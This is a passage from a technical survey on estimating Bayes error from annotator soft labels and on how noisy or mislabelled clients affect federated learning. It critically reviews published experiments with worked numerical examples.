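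Here π is the number 3.14. With 50 annotators, this is 0.002 at η = 0.1 and 0.18 at η = 0.5. Most of the bias comes from inputs with η near 0.5, so a dataset with few such inputs needs few annotators.

η is unknown in practice, so they also derived a version of the bound that needs only an upper bound on R*. For the two-class version of CIFAR-10, they inserted the Vision Transformer's test error of 0.05% and found that the bias is at most 0.28 points. This figure is too optimistic because the 0.05% was measured on the original labels, while the fifty labels per image come from CIFAR-10H, and the formula needs an upper bound on the Bayes error of the CIFAR-10H labels. The estimate from those labels is about 0.5%, and inserting that value gives a bound of about 0.95 points. The actual bias is probably much smaller.

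The bias disappears if the more probable label at each input is also known. The estimate is then the average share of votes for the less probable label, even where that share exceeds one half. At η = 0.5, three annotators now give 0.5 on average. But knowing the more probable label at every input means knowing the Bayes classifier, so this procedure measures that classifier's error on the annotators' labels.

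### Results on real data

Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, extend the method to any number of classes by averaging 1 − max_k c_k over inputs, where c_k is the probability of class k. When c_k is estimated as the share of several votes for class k, the result has the same downward bias. For datasets with a single label per input, they average the labels of all inputs within a fixed distance of each other. In a test with four Gaussian classes and two features, this reached the true R* after about 10,000 examples. This averaging is harder to apply to images, which have thousands of features and few close neighbours.

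The table shows estimates for CIFAR-10H and for Fashion-MNIST-H, for which Ishida and colleagues collected several annotations per test image of Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | Classes | Estimated Bayes error | Error of a strong model | Labels used to score the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 2 | 0.50% | 0.05% | original |
| CIFAR-10H | 10 | 4.56% | 0.5% | original |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 2 | 3.48% | 3.85% | drawn from the annotators' votes |
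| Fashion-MNIST-H | 10 | 28.25% | 3.09% | original |

In every row that uses the original labels, the model's error is about a tenth of the estimated Bayes error. Jeong and colleagues suspect that their annotators, who may not have been experts, added label noise. This is the much more likely explanation, because the annotators saw small grey versions of photographs that were originally larger and clearer. The paper also mentions overfitting to the test set as a possible reason, but that cannot plausibly account for the ten-class Fashion-MNIST result. A Bayes error of 28.25% means about 2,825 unavoidable mistakes on 10,000 images, and the model made 309. For the same dataset, the flow that Theisen and colleagues fitted had a Bayes error of 3.36%, about an eighth of Jeong and colleagues' estimate.

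Jeong and colleagues also estimated a Bayes error of about 31% for predicting whether a viewer likes a film, using 25 million ratings from the website MovieLens. They rescaled each rating, from half a star to five stars, to a number between 0 and 1 and treated it as the probability of "like". So a film that everybody gives 3.5 stars has a soft label of 0.67 and contributes an error of 0.33 to the average, although its viewers agree completely. The estimate therefore reflects lukewarm opinions as well as disagreement between viewers. It also applies only to predictors that are given the film but no information about the viewer. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that recommendation systems use data on users.

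Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error of predicting whether the committee of the machine-learning conference ICLR accepts a paper. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, weighted by the reviewers' stated confidence, and fitted a curve that turns the average into a probability of acceptance. The estimates range from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022, with 8.0% for 2023. The calculation assumes that the committee accepts each paper at random with the fitted probability. If it instead decides borderline papers by reading them, a predictor that also reads them could have an error below 8%.

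The ICLR estimate measures how predictable the committee's decisions are from the reviewers' scores, because those decisions are the labels. If the committee always followed the scores, the Bayes error would be zero, however poorly the scores reflected the papers' quality. Ushio and colleagues, who repeat the exercise with 32,829 papers, describe the figure as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but the data do not support that reading.

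### Correcting distorted soft labels

Ushio and colleagues correct for the mismatch between the CIFAR-10H votes and the original labels with calibration, which adjusts probabilities until they match observed frequencies. They need one label per input from the process of interest, here the original CIFAR-10 label, along with the distorted soft label. Their preferred method is isotonic calibration:

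1. Sort the inputs by their distorted soft labels.
2. Find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases along this order and has the smallest squared distance from the original labels.
3. Put these probabilities into the formula for soft labels.

Suppose six images have soft labels 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for "animal", and their original labels, in the same order, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The raw soft labels give a Bayes error estimate of 0.32. The original labels fall from 1 to 0 between the third and fourth images, so the best non-decreasing sequence averages those two, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The new estimate is 0.17.

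The method only needs the soft labels to rank the inputs in the same order as the true class probabilities, even if their values are wrong. Ushio and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to a constant, where n is the number of inputs. Making this guarantee ten times tighter takes a thousand times as many inputs, compared with a hundred times as many when the soft labels are the true class probabilities. Random noise in the soft labels, for instance from having few annotators, adds an error that does not shrink as the number of inputs grows.

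The isotonic estimate equals the lowest error rate that any single cut-off on the soft label achieves on the original labels. In the example, the best cut-off gets one of the six images wrong, so the estimate is 1/6. On CIFAR-10, the method therefore measures how well one could recover the original labels from the annotators' votes alone. This again uses a classifier's error as an upper estimate, with the annotators as the classifier. A network that ranks the images better than fifty annotators do can have a lower error than the estimate without overfitting.

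Soft labels can be perfectly calibrated and still inaccurate. Ushio and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes that never overlap, so R* is zero. If every input has the soft label 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated because half of the inputs are positive, but the estimate of R* is 50%.

They used FeeBee to compare several calibration methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, beta calibration fits a more flexible curve with three parameters, and histogram binning averages the labels within groups of inputs that have similar soft labels. The table gives some of the scores in percentage points. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs with 100 annotations each.

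| Calibration method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SNLI | ICLR 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.013 |
| Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| Histogram, 10 bins | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| Histogram, 100 bins | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.056 |
| Beta calibration | 2.40 | 8.80 | 1.39 | 0.012 |

Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling did well throughout, but beta calibration failed badly on Fashion-MNIST. It also did poorly on synthetic data, even though Ushio and colleagues had distorted that data with the type of curve that beta calibration can undo. The choice of method can therefore change an estimate by more than the Bayes error, and an error of that size would go unnoticed on a dataset without a FeeBee check.

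### Limits for other measures of performance

If one class is rare, the Bayes error says little. Suppose 5% of patients have a 20% chance of a disease and the others have none. The best rule for the error rate calls everyone healthy and is wrong for 1% of patients, and a program that ignores its input achieves the same. In their 2026 paper, Ushio and colleagues therefore estimate the best possible balanced error. With θ for the share of positives, it is

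½ E[min(η(X)/θ, (1 − η(X))/(1 − θ))]

In the example, the lowest possible balanced error is 2%, reached by flagging the whole 5%, while calling everyone healthy gives 50%. The paper also derives a similar formula for the best possible area under the ROC curve, which is 0.98 here. On synthetic data with distorted soft labels, both estimates were close to the true values after isotonic calibration and far off without it.

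They also extend FeeBee to these measures and find that its results depend on the type of noise added. Each measure has two formulas that are equal for the whole population but differ on a sample. For the balanced error, one formula did better on four of six datasets when the added noise drew the two labels with equal probability. The other did better on all six when they averaged over many kinds of noise. They recommend averaging because its results agree best with how much the estimates vary between resampled datasets.

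Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error a classifier can reach under a fairness constraint, such as giving positive answers at nearly the same rate in two demographic groups. The best classifier still compares η(x) with a threshold, but each group has its own. They estimate the thresholds from one part of the soft labels and the error from the rest. Doing this for each permitted level of unfairness gives a curve of the lowest possible error. For one real dataset, they took the soft labels from a logistic regression. No competing algorithm got below the curve, but the curve depends on how accurate the regression's probabilities are.

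### Has a model reached the limit?

Ishida and colleagues suggest that the Vision Transformer has reached, or is about to reach, the Bayes error of CIFAR-10H. Its test error on the original CIFAR-10 labels was below the estimated Bayes error in all four two-class versions of the dataset that they tried. They first suspected that the model had overfitted the test set, so they tested it on a version without the duplicated images and on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs made to resemble the original. The errors rose a little on the version without duplicates and much more on CIFAR-10.1, so some overfitting is possible. But they were still below the estimate, so Ishida and colleagues turned to the difference between the original labels and those of CIFAR-10H.

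They scored the model on labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. If 80% of annotators call an image an animal, a model that answers "animal" is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the original label was. The model's error on these labels was equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

This comparison cannot reveal overfitting. The new labels come from the same votes as the estimate, so every model's expected error on them is at least as high as the estimate. A model attains the minimum by choosing the majority's answer for every image. A model that had memorised the original test labels would also come close, because the original label and the majority's answer nearly always coincide. The result therefore supports the claim that the model is near the limit for labels drawn from these annotators, but it does not show how near the model is to the limit for the original labels. The model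 makes only about five mistakes in 10,000 images on the original labels.

ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, had an error of 3.85% on two-class Fashion-MNIST-H with labels drawn from the votes, while the estimated Bayes error was 3.48%. Ishida and colleagues conclude that small improvements may still be possible. Their conclusion is fair, since both numbers refer to the same labels and the gap of 0.37 points is several times the sampling error.

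If a model's error and the estimated Bayes error refer to different labels, a match between them is weak evidence that the model is optimal, because the estimate may be wrong. Too few annotators make it too low, so a model that has reached the Bayes error seems to have room for improvement. Careless or poorly informed annotators make it too high, so a mediocre model seems optimal. If annotators choose the wrong one of two labels 5% of the time on a task with no real ambiguity, the estimate is 5%, and a model with a 5% error looks optimal although a better one could reach zero. The two biases can also cancel each other out.

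Estimating the Bayes error is harder for a client in federated training than for a benchmark's designers. The client usually has one label per input, and the soft-label formula then gives zero however noisy the data are. Even with true soft labels for 500 inputs, the bound of Ishida and colleagues would guarantee the estimate of its local Bayes error only to within about 3 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a client at 10% from one at 13%.

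## Federated training experiments with noisy clients

A client with one label per input cannot use the soft-label formula, but it can train a network on its own data and measure the uncertainty of the network's predictions. Carey and Wu score noisy clients this way. Their experiments are meant to show that a large, noisy client makes the shared model worse, and that weighting clients by noise corrects this.

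### Five clients with different amounts of noise

Carey and Wu simulate five clients that train a small network with one hidden layer. In one experiment the clients hold handwritten digits, some of them ordinary MNIST images and others ambiguous images that could pass for more than one digit. In the other they hold pictures of 14 types of traffic sign, some clear and some with lens glare. To make the clients' data differ, Carey and Wu sort the clean and ambiguous images separately by class, cut each sorted list into blocks called shards, and give every client 20 shards in a different mixture.

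Before joint training starts, each client computes its score v, the average entropy of its own network's predictions on its training images. The network's last step, the softmax, turns its outputs into one probability per class. The entropy of these probabilities is zero if one class has probability 1 and highest if all classes are equally likely.

The table gives the scores and the accuracy, in percent, of the networks that the clients trained alone.

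| Client | Clean + ambiguous shards | Digits: v | Own test data | Clean test images | Signs: v | Own test data | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 + 1 | 0.03 | 96.4 | 76.1 | 0.36 | 98.1 | 71.6 |
| 2 | 15 + 5 | 0.06 | 94.5 | 77.3 | 0.49 | 96.9 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 | 0.12 | 93.8 | 69.8 | 0.50 | 96.3 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 5 + 10 | 0.19 | 91.3 | 68.2 | 0.82 | 93.2 | 48.1 |
| 5 | 1 + 19 | 0.23 | 91.0 | 65.6 | 0.91 | 89.4 | 46.4 |

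(The paper lists only 15 shards for client 4, probably a misprint.)

Within each experiment, v correctly ranks the clients by their share of ambiguous images, but it is a poor measure of their Bayes errors. The cleanest client with traffic signs has a higher score than the noisiest client with digits (0.36 against 0.23), yet its network has a lower error rate on its own test data (2% against 9%). The entropy also includes the network's own uncertainty, which can come from short training or a small architecture.

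The score can also be too low. If a network's probabilities are correct, its error rate is at most 0.72 times its average entropy (with natural logarithms). Client 1's score of 0.03 on the digits would limit its error to about 2.2%, but it misclassifies 3.6% of its own test images, so its network is apparently too confident.

In the columns for clean test images, Client 1, which has almost only clean digits, classifies 96.4% of its own test images correctly but only 76.1% of those in the common test set. Noise can't explain this 20-point gap. It probably arose because sorting the images by class gave Client 1 few or no examples of some digits. Client 1's result on the common test set also has a margin of ±14 points, which is larger than the difference between the cleanest and noisiest clients.

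### One large client, clean or noisy

As motivation for their method, Carey and Wu trained a shared model on the digits with plain FedAvg in three settings.

| Setting | Shared model on clean test digits | Shared model on the clients' own data |
|---|---|---|
| All five clients mostly clean | 87.74% | 91.5% to 95.2% |
| One large clean client, four mostly ambiguous | 89.83% | 79.1% to 94.5% |
| One large ambiguous client, four mostly clean | 83.55% | 85.1% to 92.3% |

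They report that the last two settings had similar total amounts of clean data, and attribute the drop from 89.83% to 83.55% to FedAvg's weights, which give the large client more influence whether or not its data are clean.

The result fits their explanation, but it also fits others. The researchers did not repeat the third setting with different client weights, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the weights. They warn that a client's accuracy may not be comparable across settings because the data splits differ. The same caution applies to the shared model, because the splits also determine which digits the large client holds. The researchers report a single number for each setting, with no margin of error.

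The noisy client's Bayes error cannot explain the shared model's high error, because the shared model is tested on clean images. Other networks have reached an error of 0.21% on MNIST, so the lowest possible error on these images is at most about 0.2%. In the third setting the shared model is wrong on 16.45% of them, and nearly all of this is excess error that better training could remove.

Most of the error was also present without the noisy client. In the first setting, where every client had mostly clean data, the shared model misclassified 12.26% of the test images. The uneven spread of digits among the clients, the small network and the averaging of separately trained models could all have contributed.

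The large noisy client may well have made the shared model worse. A network learns little about clean images from ambiguous ones, so it learns clean digits more slowly when ambiguous images get most of the training weight. The resulting error is estimation or optimisation error, which a different training method could reduce.

### Weights based on noise

In their main comparison Carey and Wu minimise

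Σ_k v_k^γ F_k(w)^(1+β)

where F_k is client k's average loss. Setting γ = −1 favours clients with low scores, γ = 1 favours clients with high scores, and γ = 0 ignores the scores. A positive β shifts attention to clients whose loss is high. With γ = −1 and β = 0, the cleanest digit client gets 49% of the weight and the noisiest gets 6%.

Every client in this comparison has 20 shards, so there is no large noisy client. If the shards are equal in size, FedAvg already gives all clients about the same weight. The table lists accuracy on clean test images.

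| Method | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93.83 ± 1.27 | 97.73 ± 0.06 |
| q-FedAvg, q = 0 | 91.24 ± 1.45 | 98.57 ± 0.60 |
| Scores ignored, β = 0 | 91.08 ± 1.86 | 98.44 ± 0.86 |
| Scores ignored, β = 0.1 | 93.44 ± 0.95 | 98.39 ± 0.75 |
| Clean clients favoured, β = 0 | 92.97 ± 1.43 | 98.61 ± 0.54 |
| Clean clients favoured, β = 0.1 | 94.26 ± 1.40 | 98.39 ± 0.48 |
| Noisy clients favoured, β = 0 | 92.37 ± 0.91 | 98.00 ± 0.83 |

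The best noise-weighted variant beats FedAvg by 0.43 points on the digits and 0.88 on the signs. On the digits, the gain is only about a third of the ± margins, which the paper doesn't define.

Comparing variants with the same β isolates the effect of the noise scores. On the digits, favouring clean clients adds 1.89 points at β = 0 and 0.82 at β = 0.1. On the signs, it adds 0.17 points at β = 0 and nothing at β = 0.1. Nearly all of the gain over FedAvg on the signs therefore comes from something other than the scores, and even favouring the noisy clients beat FedAvg there.

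q-FedAvg is an existing method that gives more weight to clients with a high loss, and Carey and Wu note that it turns into FedAvg as q goes to zero. In their results the two differ by 2.59 points on the digits, in FedAvg's favour, and by 0.84 on the signs, in the other direction. If two methods that should nearly coincide can differ this much, details such as the step size matter as much as the noise weights.

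Favouring the clean clients can also reduce accuracy for noisy ones. With the best variant on the digits, the noisiest client reached 82.07% accuracy on its own data, against 87.33% with FedAvg and 91.00% with the network it had trained alone. Carey and Wu suspect that the variant with β = 0 did worse on the digits because the shared model learned too little from the clients with high scores. If so, the noisy clients' data were useful, and it is best to give those clients less weight rather than none.

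On clean images, joint training improved accuracy far more than any choice of weights did. FedAvg reached 93.83% on the digits and 97.73% on the signs, while no client training alone exceeded 77.3% on the digits or 71.6% on the signs.

### Randomly flipped labels

Noise can come from ambiguous images or from wrong labels. Ke, Huang and Liu (2022) studied wrong labels in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*. In their simplest experiment, two clients each held half of MNIST, and a chosen share of each client's labels was changed to random wrong digits. They varied the share from 0 to 90% in steps of ten points, separately for each client, which gives 100 combinations. Only the training labels were noisy.

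The shared model's accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the number of wrong labels grew. A linear fit explained 98% of the variation.

In theory, the lowest possible error should hardly have changed. With ten classes and evenly spread wrong labels, the Bayes classifier stays the same until 90% of the labels are wrong. The clients' datasets are equally large, so the pooled noise rate is the average of the two rates, and it reaches 90% in only one of the 100 combinations. In the other 99, the best classifier for the noisy pooled labels is also the best one for the true labels, so the lost accuracy is excess error.

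Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a model that copies memorised labels is wrong about as often as the labels are. Ke and colleagues did not check whether their network had memorised the MNIST labels, but they saw overfitting on CIFAR-10.

In one experiment, Ke and colleagues used 4 and then 15 clients, all with the same noise rate of between 0 and 8%. They chose this range because human annotators have an error rate of around 4.8%. They trained with FedAvg and with SCAFFOLD and FedNova, two variants that correct for differences between the clients' local training. The training loss fell more slowly when more labels were wrong. The test accuracy of all three methods declined after about 20 rounds, and declined more with more noise. Ke and colleagues describe this as overfitting at high noise levels, although the noise in this experiment never exceeded 8%.

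The decline after round 20 is evidence that the loss was avoidable, because the same clients with the same labels had already produced a better model. Stopping earlier would have kept that model.

In a further experiment with 30 clients, the wrong labels came from an image classifier that was right 78.74% of the time, so the errors fell on difficult images, as a human annotator's would. Accuracy again decreased as the noise rate rose.

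Ke and colleagues also prove a bound that grows linearly with the label noise, and they present the straight line as confirmation of it. But the bound limits a different quantity, the gap between a model's loss on the noisy distribution and its loss on the clean one. Even a model that always predicts the true label has such a gap, because it disagrees with every mislabelled record. So the bound can grow linearly while the model's accuracy on true labels stays at 100%.

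Ke, Huang and Liu acknowledge in *On the Impact of Label Noise in Federated Learning*, the later conference version, that test data can also be noisy, but they assume it is clean to simplify the analysis. They also claim that averaging the clients' parameters always produces a linear relation between noise and performance. An upper bound cannot establish this, because the true effect may be much smaller than the bound.

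### A large client with bad data, with and without a server

*The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) studies how bad data spread when there is no server. It addresses a different question, but it is the closest thing to a test of one large client with bad labels. The study simulates 50 clients with MNIST digits. Each client repeatedly trains its own model, sends it to its neighbours in a network, and averages the models it receives, weighted by dataset size. A few clients are hubs with many neighbours, and most have only one neighbour.

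To create bad data, the researchers used a generative model to make images of nines resemble fours, but kept the label "nine". They altered up to 90% of all nines and put them either on a single hub or on many clients, starting with the best connected. They ran the same tests with a server and FedAvg. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, before and after they altered 90% of the nines.

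| Clients with altered nines | Digit | With a server | Without a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | fours | 0.986 → 0.952 | 0.986 → 0.927 |
| One hub | nines | 0.976 → 0.929 | 0.976 → 0.886 |
| 45 of the 50 clients | fours | 0.992 → 0.666 | 0.989 → 0.640 |
| 45 of the 50 clients | nines | 0.985 → 0.790 | 0.982 → 0.758 |

The hub holds about 5,400 of MNIST's roughly 5,900 nines, all altered, in addition to an ordinary client's share of the other digits, which is about 1,100 images. It is therefore about six times as large as any other client, and 83% of its images have misleading labels. Its presence lowered the shared model's F1 on the two digits by three to five points.

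With a server, the hub has six times the data of any other client but only 11% of the total weight, because there are 49 others. When the same altered images are spread over 45 clients, those clients have about 90% of the weight, and hardly any of them has trained on a genuine nine. The share of the total weight that belongs to clients with bad labels matters more than whether one of them is large. In Carey and Wu's demonstration, there are only five clients, so one can easily have most of the weight.

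Sabella and colleagues argue that averaging prevents any single client from having too much influence, but this explanation is incomplete when there is no server. If a client's only neighbour is the hub, their size-based weights give the hub's model about 85% of the average. Such clients retrain on their own clean data in every round, which probably undoes much of the damage. In a run where 90% of the nines were bad and spread out, clients with a neighbour that had clean data also did better than the rest of the network.

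The researchers also trained one network on all the data in one place. Its F1 score on the fours fell from 0.991 to 0.837, a larger drop than when the bad data was on a single hub. The pooled data contains about 5,800 genuine fours and 5,400 altered nines that look like fours, so an image that looks like a four has the label "four" only about 52% of the time. The best possible classifier would still answer "four", but the margin is so narrow that a real network often gets it wrong.

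The damage was pronounced only when the altered nines were nearly indistinguishable from fours. When Sabella and colleagues used images halfway between the two digits, the effects were much milder. These images are closer to the ambiguous digits in Carey and Wu's experiments, which suggests that ambiguous inputs do less harm than clear inputs with wrong labels. These results cover one pair of digits in an easy dataset, and overall accuracy never fell by more than about ten points.

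### What better methods recover

If a method gets higher accuracy than FedAvg from the same clients and labels, at least the difference was excess error in FedAvg's model.

Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, propose a method called MaskedOptim that needs no extra data. It works as follows:

1. All clients train a shared model in nearly the usual way for 30 rounds.
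2. Each client reports the model's average loss on each class of its data. From these reports the server sorts the clients into a cleaner and a noisier group.
3. The cleaner clients carry on as before. A noisier client treats its labels as adjustable: it keeps a probability for every class of every image, starts from the recorded label, and lets training update these probabilities along with the network.
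4. The noisier clients also push the network towards confident answers, but only on the 80% of images in each batch with the smallest loss, because small losses suggest correct labels.
5. The server combines the models by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. An outlying model has less influence on this point than on an average.

*Dawid-Skene-model-based label-noise mitigation for federated learning* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents FedDS, a method that leaves local training unchanged and changes only the weight each client gets in aggregation. The clients' models classify unlabelled images held by the server. FedDS then applies the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining labels from unreliable annotators, and treats each client's model as an annotator. It estimates the true labels from the clients' predictions, then estimates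 how often each client confuses one class with another, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each client's weight is its estimated accuracy, averaged over the classes.

Both groups simulated 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The table compares the two methods with FedAvg on accuracy against test labels. For Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, it uses recall averaged over the classes, which equals accuracy when all classes are equally common in the test set.

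| Data | Wrong training labels | FedAvg | Better method | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random, 0 to 40% by client | 62.96 | 71.31 (MaskedOptim) | 8.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | random, 0 to 80% by client | 45.34 | 61.66 (MaskedOptim) | 16.32 |
| CIFAR-10N, uneven classes | human errors, 40% | 73.40 | 81.35 (MaskedOptim) | 7.95 |
| CIFAR-10N, even classes | human errors, 40% | 87.25 | 87.77 (MaskedOptim) | 0.52 |
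| Clothing1M | errors from shopping websites, 39% | 69.26 | 71.89 (MaskedOptim) | 2.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | random, 10 to 100% by client | 55.15 | 59.39 (FedDS) | 4.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | similar classes confused, 10 to 100% by client | 53.77 | 58.65 (FedDS) | 4.88 |

The two rows for CIFAR-10N, whose label errors come from real annotators, show the effect of an uneven spread of classes separately from that of noise, because both use the same images and the same wrong labels. FedAvg reached 87.25% accuracy when Jiang and colleagues divided the images evenly among clients, and 73.40% when some clients had many images of one class and few of another. The uneven split therefore lowered accuracy by almost 14 points at the same noise rate. MaskedOptim recovered eight of those points, although it is a method for noisy labels. Someone who saw only the 73.40% and knew that 40% of the labels were wrong might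 have attributed all of the error to noise.

The amount of label noise is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. With random flip rates of 0 to 40%, about 20% of the labels were wrong on average, and FedAvg reached 62.96% accuracy. It reached 73.40% with labels from human annotators, even though twice as many were wrong and the data split was equally uneven.

The recovered points are a lower bound on the excess error, which is much larger than that bound when labels are flipped at random. As with Ke and colleagues' digits, random flips do not change the Bayes classifier as long as fewer than 90% of the pooled labels are wrong, and good models classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10's clean test images correctly. In the second row, MaskedOptim recovered 16 of more than 50 points of excess error.

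A method can also fail to recover any lost performance. Jiang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of each client's labels in AG News, a set of news texts. FedAvg then had an F1 score of 63.13% and MaskedOptim 63.01%. FedProx reached 65.10%, so the other two had not reached the limit. FedProx only keeps each client's model from drifting far from the shared one and was not designed for label noise. With up to 80% of each client's labels flipped, FedAvg scored 58.77%, MaskedOptim 57.33% and FedProx 61.82%.

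Excluding suspicious clients can make the shared model worse. Krum, a method for defending against malicious clients, keeps only the update closest to the others. In the first row's setting it had an average recall of 36.27%, far below FedAvg's 62.96%. When classes are unevenly spread across clients, a client may look suspicious because it is one of the few with pictures of a certain class, such as frogs.

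FedDS has a small advantage over FedAvg because it also uses the server's unlabelled images, which are 10% of the original training set, though only to set the weights. Dong and colleagues compared it with two methods that need clean labels for the server's images, and FedDS came first in three of nine settings and second in the other six.

In the last row of the table, the noise does change the best prediction for some images. Dong and colleagues relabelled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs, at rates from 10% to 100% depending on the client. The average rate is 55%, so most trucks in the pooled data are labelled "automobile". The best classifier for the pooled labels gets all four relabelled classes wrong, so its accuracy on the true labels is 60%.

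The 60% limit depends on the client weights as well as the data. Suppose FedDS knew every client's reliability exactly. A client with a flip rate above one half learns the wrong answer for four of the ten classes, so its weight would be 0.6, while a client with a lower rate would have a weight of 1. The weighted share of trucks with the wrong label would then drop from 55% to about 49%, and the correct label would narrowly win. FedDS's measured 58.65% is below the 60% limit, so the experiment does not show whether the method corrected any of the four classes.

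The Bayes error on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs, is unknown. Jiang and colleagues also report each method's best test accuracy there, which slightly overstates how well every method does. They note that centralised training still gives better results than the federated methods, so some of the remaining error probably comes from the federated training itself.

### Simulated clients and real ones

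These experiments all create their clients by splitting public datasets. Carey and Wu's example of three hospitals classifying brain tumours, one of them with poor scanners, is hypothetical. Ke and colleagues justify their two-client experiment with a real partnership between the insurer Swiss Re and the bank WeBank, but they use MNIST data. CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M contain real labelling errors, but the experimenters decided which client got which image. The experiments therefore leave out differences between sites in how people label the same case, such as when two hospitals follow different guidelines.

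None of these experiments measured how often two sites disagree about the same case, and none estimated a client's local Bayes error from repeated labels. Carey and Wu's entropy score comes closest, but it has the weaknesses described above.

A real federation could estimate both quantities by having several people at each site label a common set of cases. Suppose that for a certain kind of borderline scan, radiologists at hospital A report a tumour 70% of the time and those at hospital B 30% of the time. Two radiologists from the same hospital then disagree on 42% of these scans, and two from different hospitals disagree on 58%. The 16-point difference arises because the hospitals apply different standards. If A and B have equal numbers of these scans, separate models can reach an error of 30% on them, while a shared model that doesn't know the hospital has an error of 50%. If radiologists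 at both hospitals reported a tumour 70% of the time, any two would disagree on 42% of the scans, whether or not they worked at the same hospital, and the shared model could match the separate ones at 30%.

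## Experiments that score each client against its own Bayes error

When a server minimises an average of the clients' losses with fixed weights, each client's minimum loss adds only a constant, so it does not affect the best shared model. Some federated methods instead give a client more weight when its loss is large, so a client with a high local Bayes error can pull the shared model away from what works for the other clients. Subtracting each client's minimum loss before comparing the clients prevents this, but it requires estimating those minimum losses.

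### Methods that favour clients with high losses

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that nobody knows which mix of clients will use the finished model. FedAvg trains for the mix in the training data, which depends on such things as which phones were charging and online. They instead minimise the loss on the worst possible mix. An average of several losses is never higher than the largest of them, so the worst mix consists of the worst client alone, and the objective is

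min over w of max_k F_k(w)

At each step, their algorithm updates the model to lower the current weighted loss, then shifts weight towards clients with high loss. It returns the average of the models from all steps.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, propose a softer version called q-FFL, which raises the losses to a power:

Σ_k p_k F_k(w)^(q+1) / (q + 1)

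Here p_k is client k's ordinary weight, and the gradient of its term is p_k F_k^q times the gradient of F_k. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 4 counts four times as much as it would with a loss of 1. A very large q gives worst-client training. In the training method, q-FedAvg, each client multiplies its update by F_k^q, and the server chooses the step size to suit q. Li and colleagues report that q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average, with the same average accuracy.

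*FEDERAGE* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) is a recent objective of this type, designed to protect clients that rarely connect to the server. It mixes the ordinary average loss with the average over the worst share α of the data batches, and each client stores only one extra number. If training uses only the worst tenth of the batches, the paper's bound on the remaining error is ten times as large. The method ranks batches by raw loss, so a client with very noisy labels could fill the worst tenth even if the model predicted its labels as well as possible.

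### How a high minimum loss distorts them

Suppose the model is a single number w, trained on squared loss. Client A's measurements have mean 0 and variance 4, and client B's measurements are always 1. Their expected losses are

F_A(w) = w² + 4 and F_B(w) = (w − 1)²

Client A's minimum loss is 4 and B's is 0. The table shows the best w under different objectives, with equal client weights unless stated otherwise.

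| Objective | Best w | A's excess loss | B's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average loss, A has 90% of the data | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| q-FFL with q = 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Worse of the two losses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worse of the two excess losses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A's loss exceeds B's whenever w is above −1.5, so worst-client training minimises A's loss alone, giving w = 0. Compared with w = 0.5, this lowers A's loss from 4.25 to 4 and raises B's from 0.25 to 1. Less noise can also favour A. If A's minimum loss is c, worst-client training gives w = (1 − c)/2 for c up to 1, and w = 0 for any higher c. At c = 0.5, B's excess loss is 0.56 and A's is 0.06.

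Minimising the average loss with equal weights happens to give the same w as minimising the worse excess, because the two clients' losses have the same shape. When client A has 90% of the data, weighting the average by data size gives a different w, but minimising the worse excess still gives w = 0.5.

Mohri and colleagues constructed a similar pair of clients to argue for worst-client training. Both clients have the same single input, but the first client's label is always 1 and the second's is a fair coin toss. The model outputs a probability p for label 1 and is scored by log loss, whose minimum is 0 for the first client and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the second.

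| Objective | Best p | Loss: certain client, coin-toss client | Excess: certain client, coin-toss client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.29, 0.84 | 0.29, 0.14 |
| Worse loss | 0.5 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69, 0 |
| Worse excess | 0.8 | 0.22, 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.92 | 0.22, 0.22 |

Mohri and colleagues point out that minimising the average loss leaves the worse client, whose label is a coin toss, with a loss of 0.84 when 0.69 is possible. Worst-client training lowers that client's loss by 0.14, but it also predicts a coin toss for the other client, whose label is certain, and raises its loss by 0.41.

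### Worst-client training in experiments

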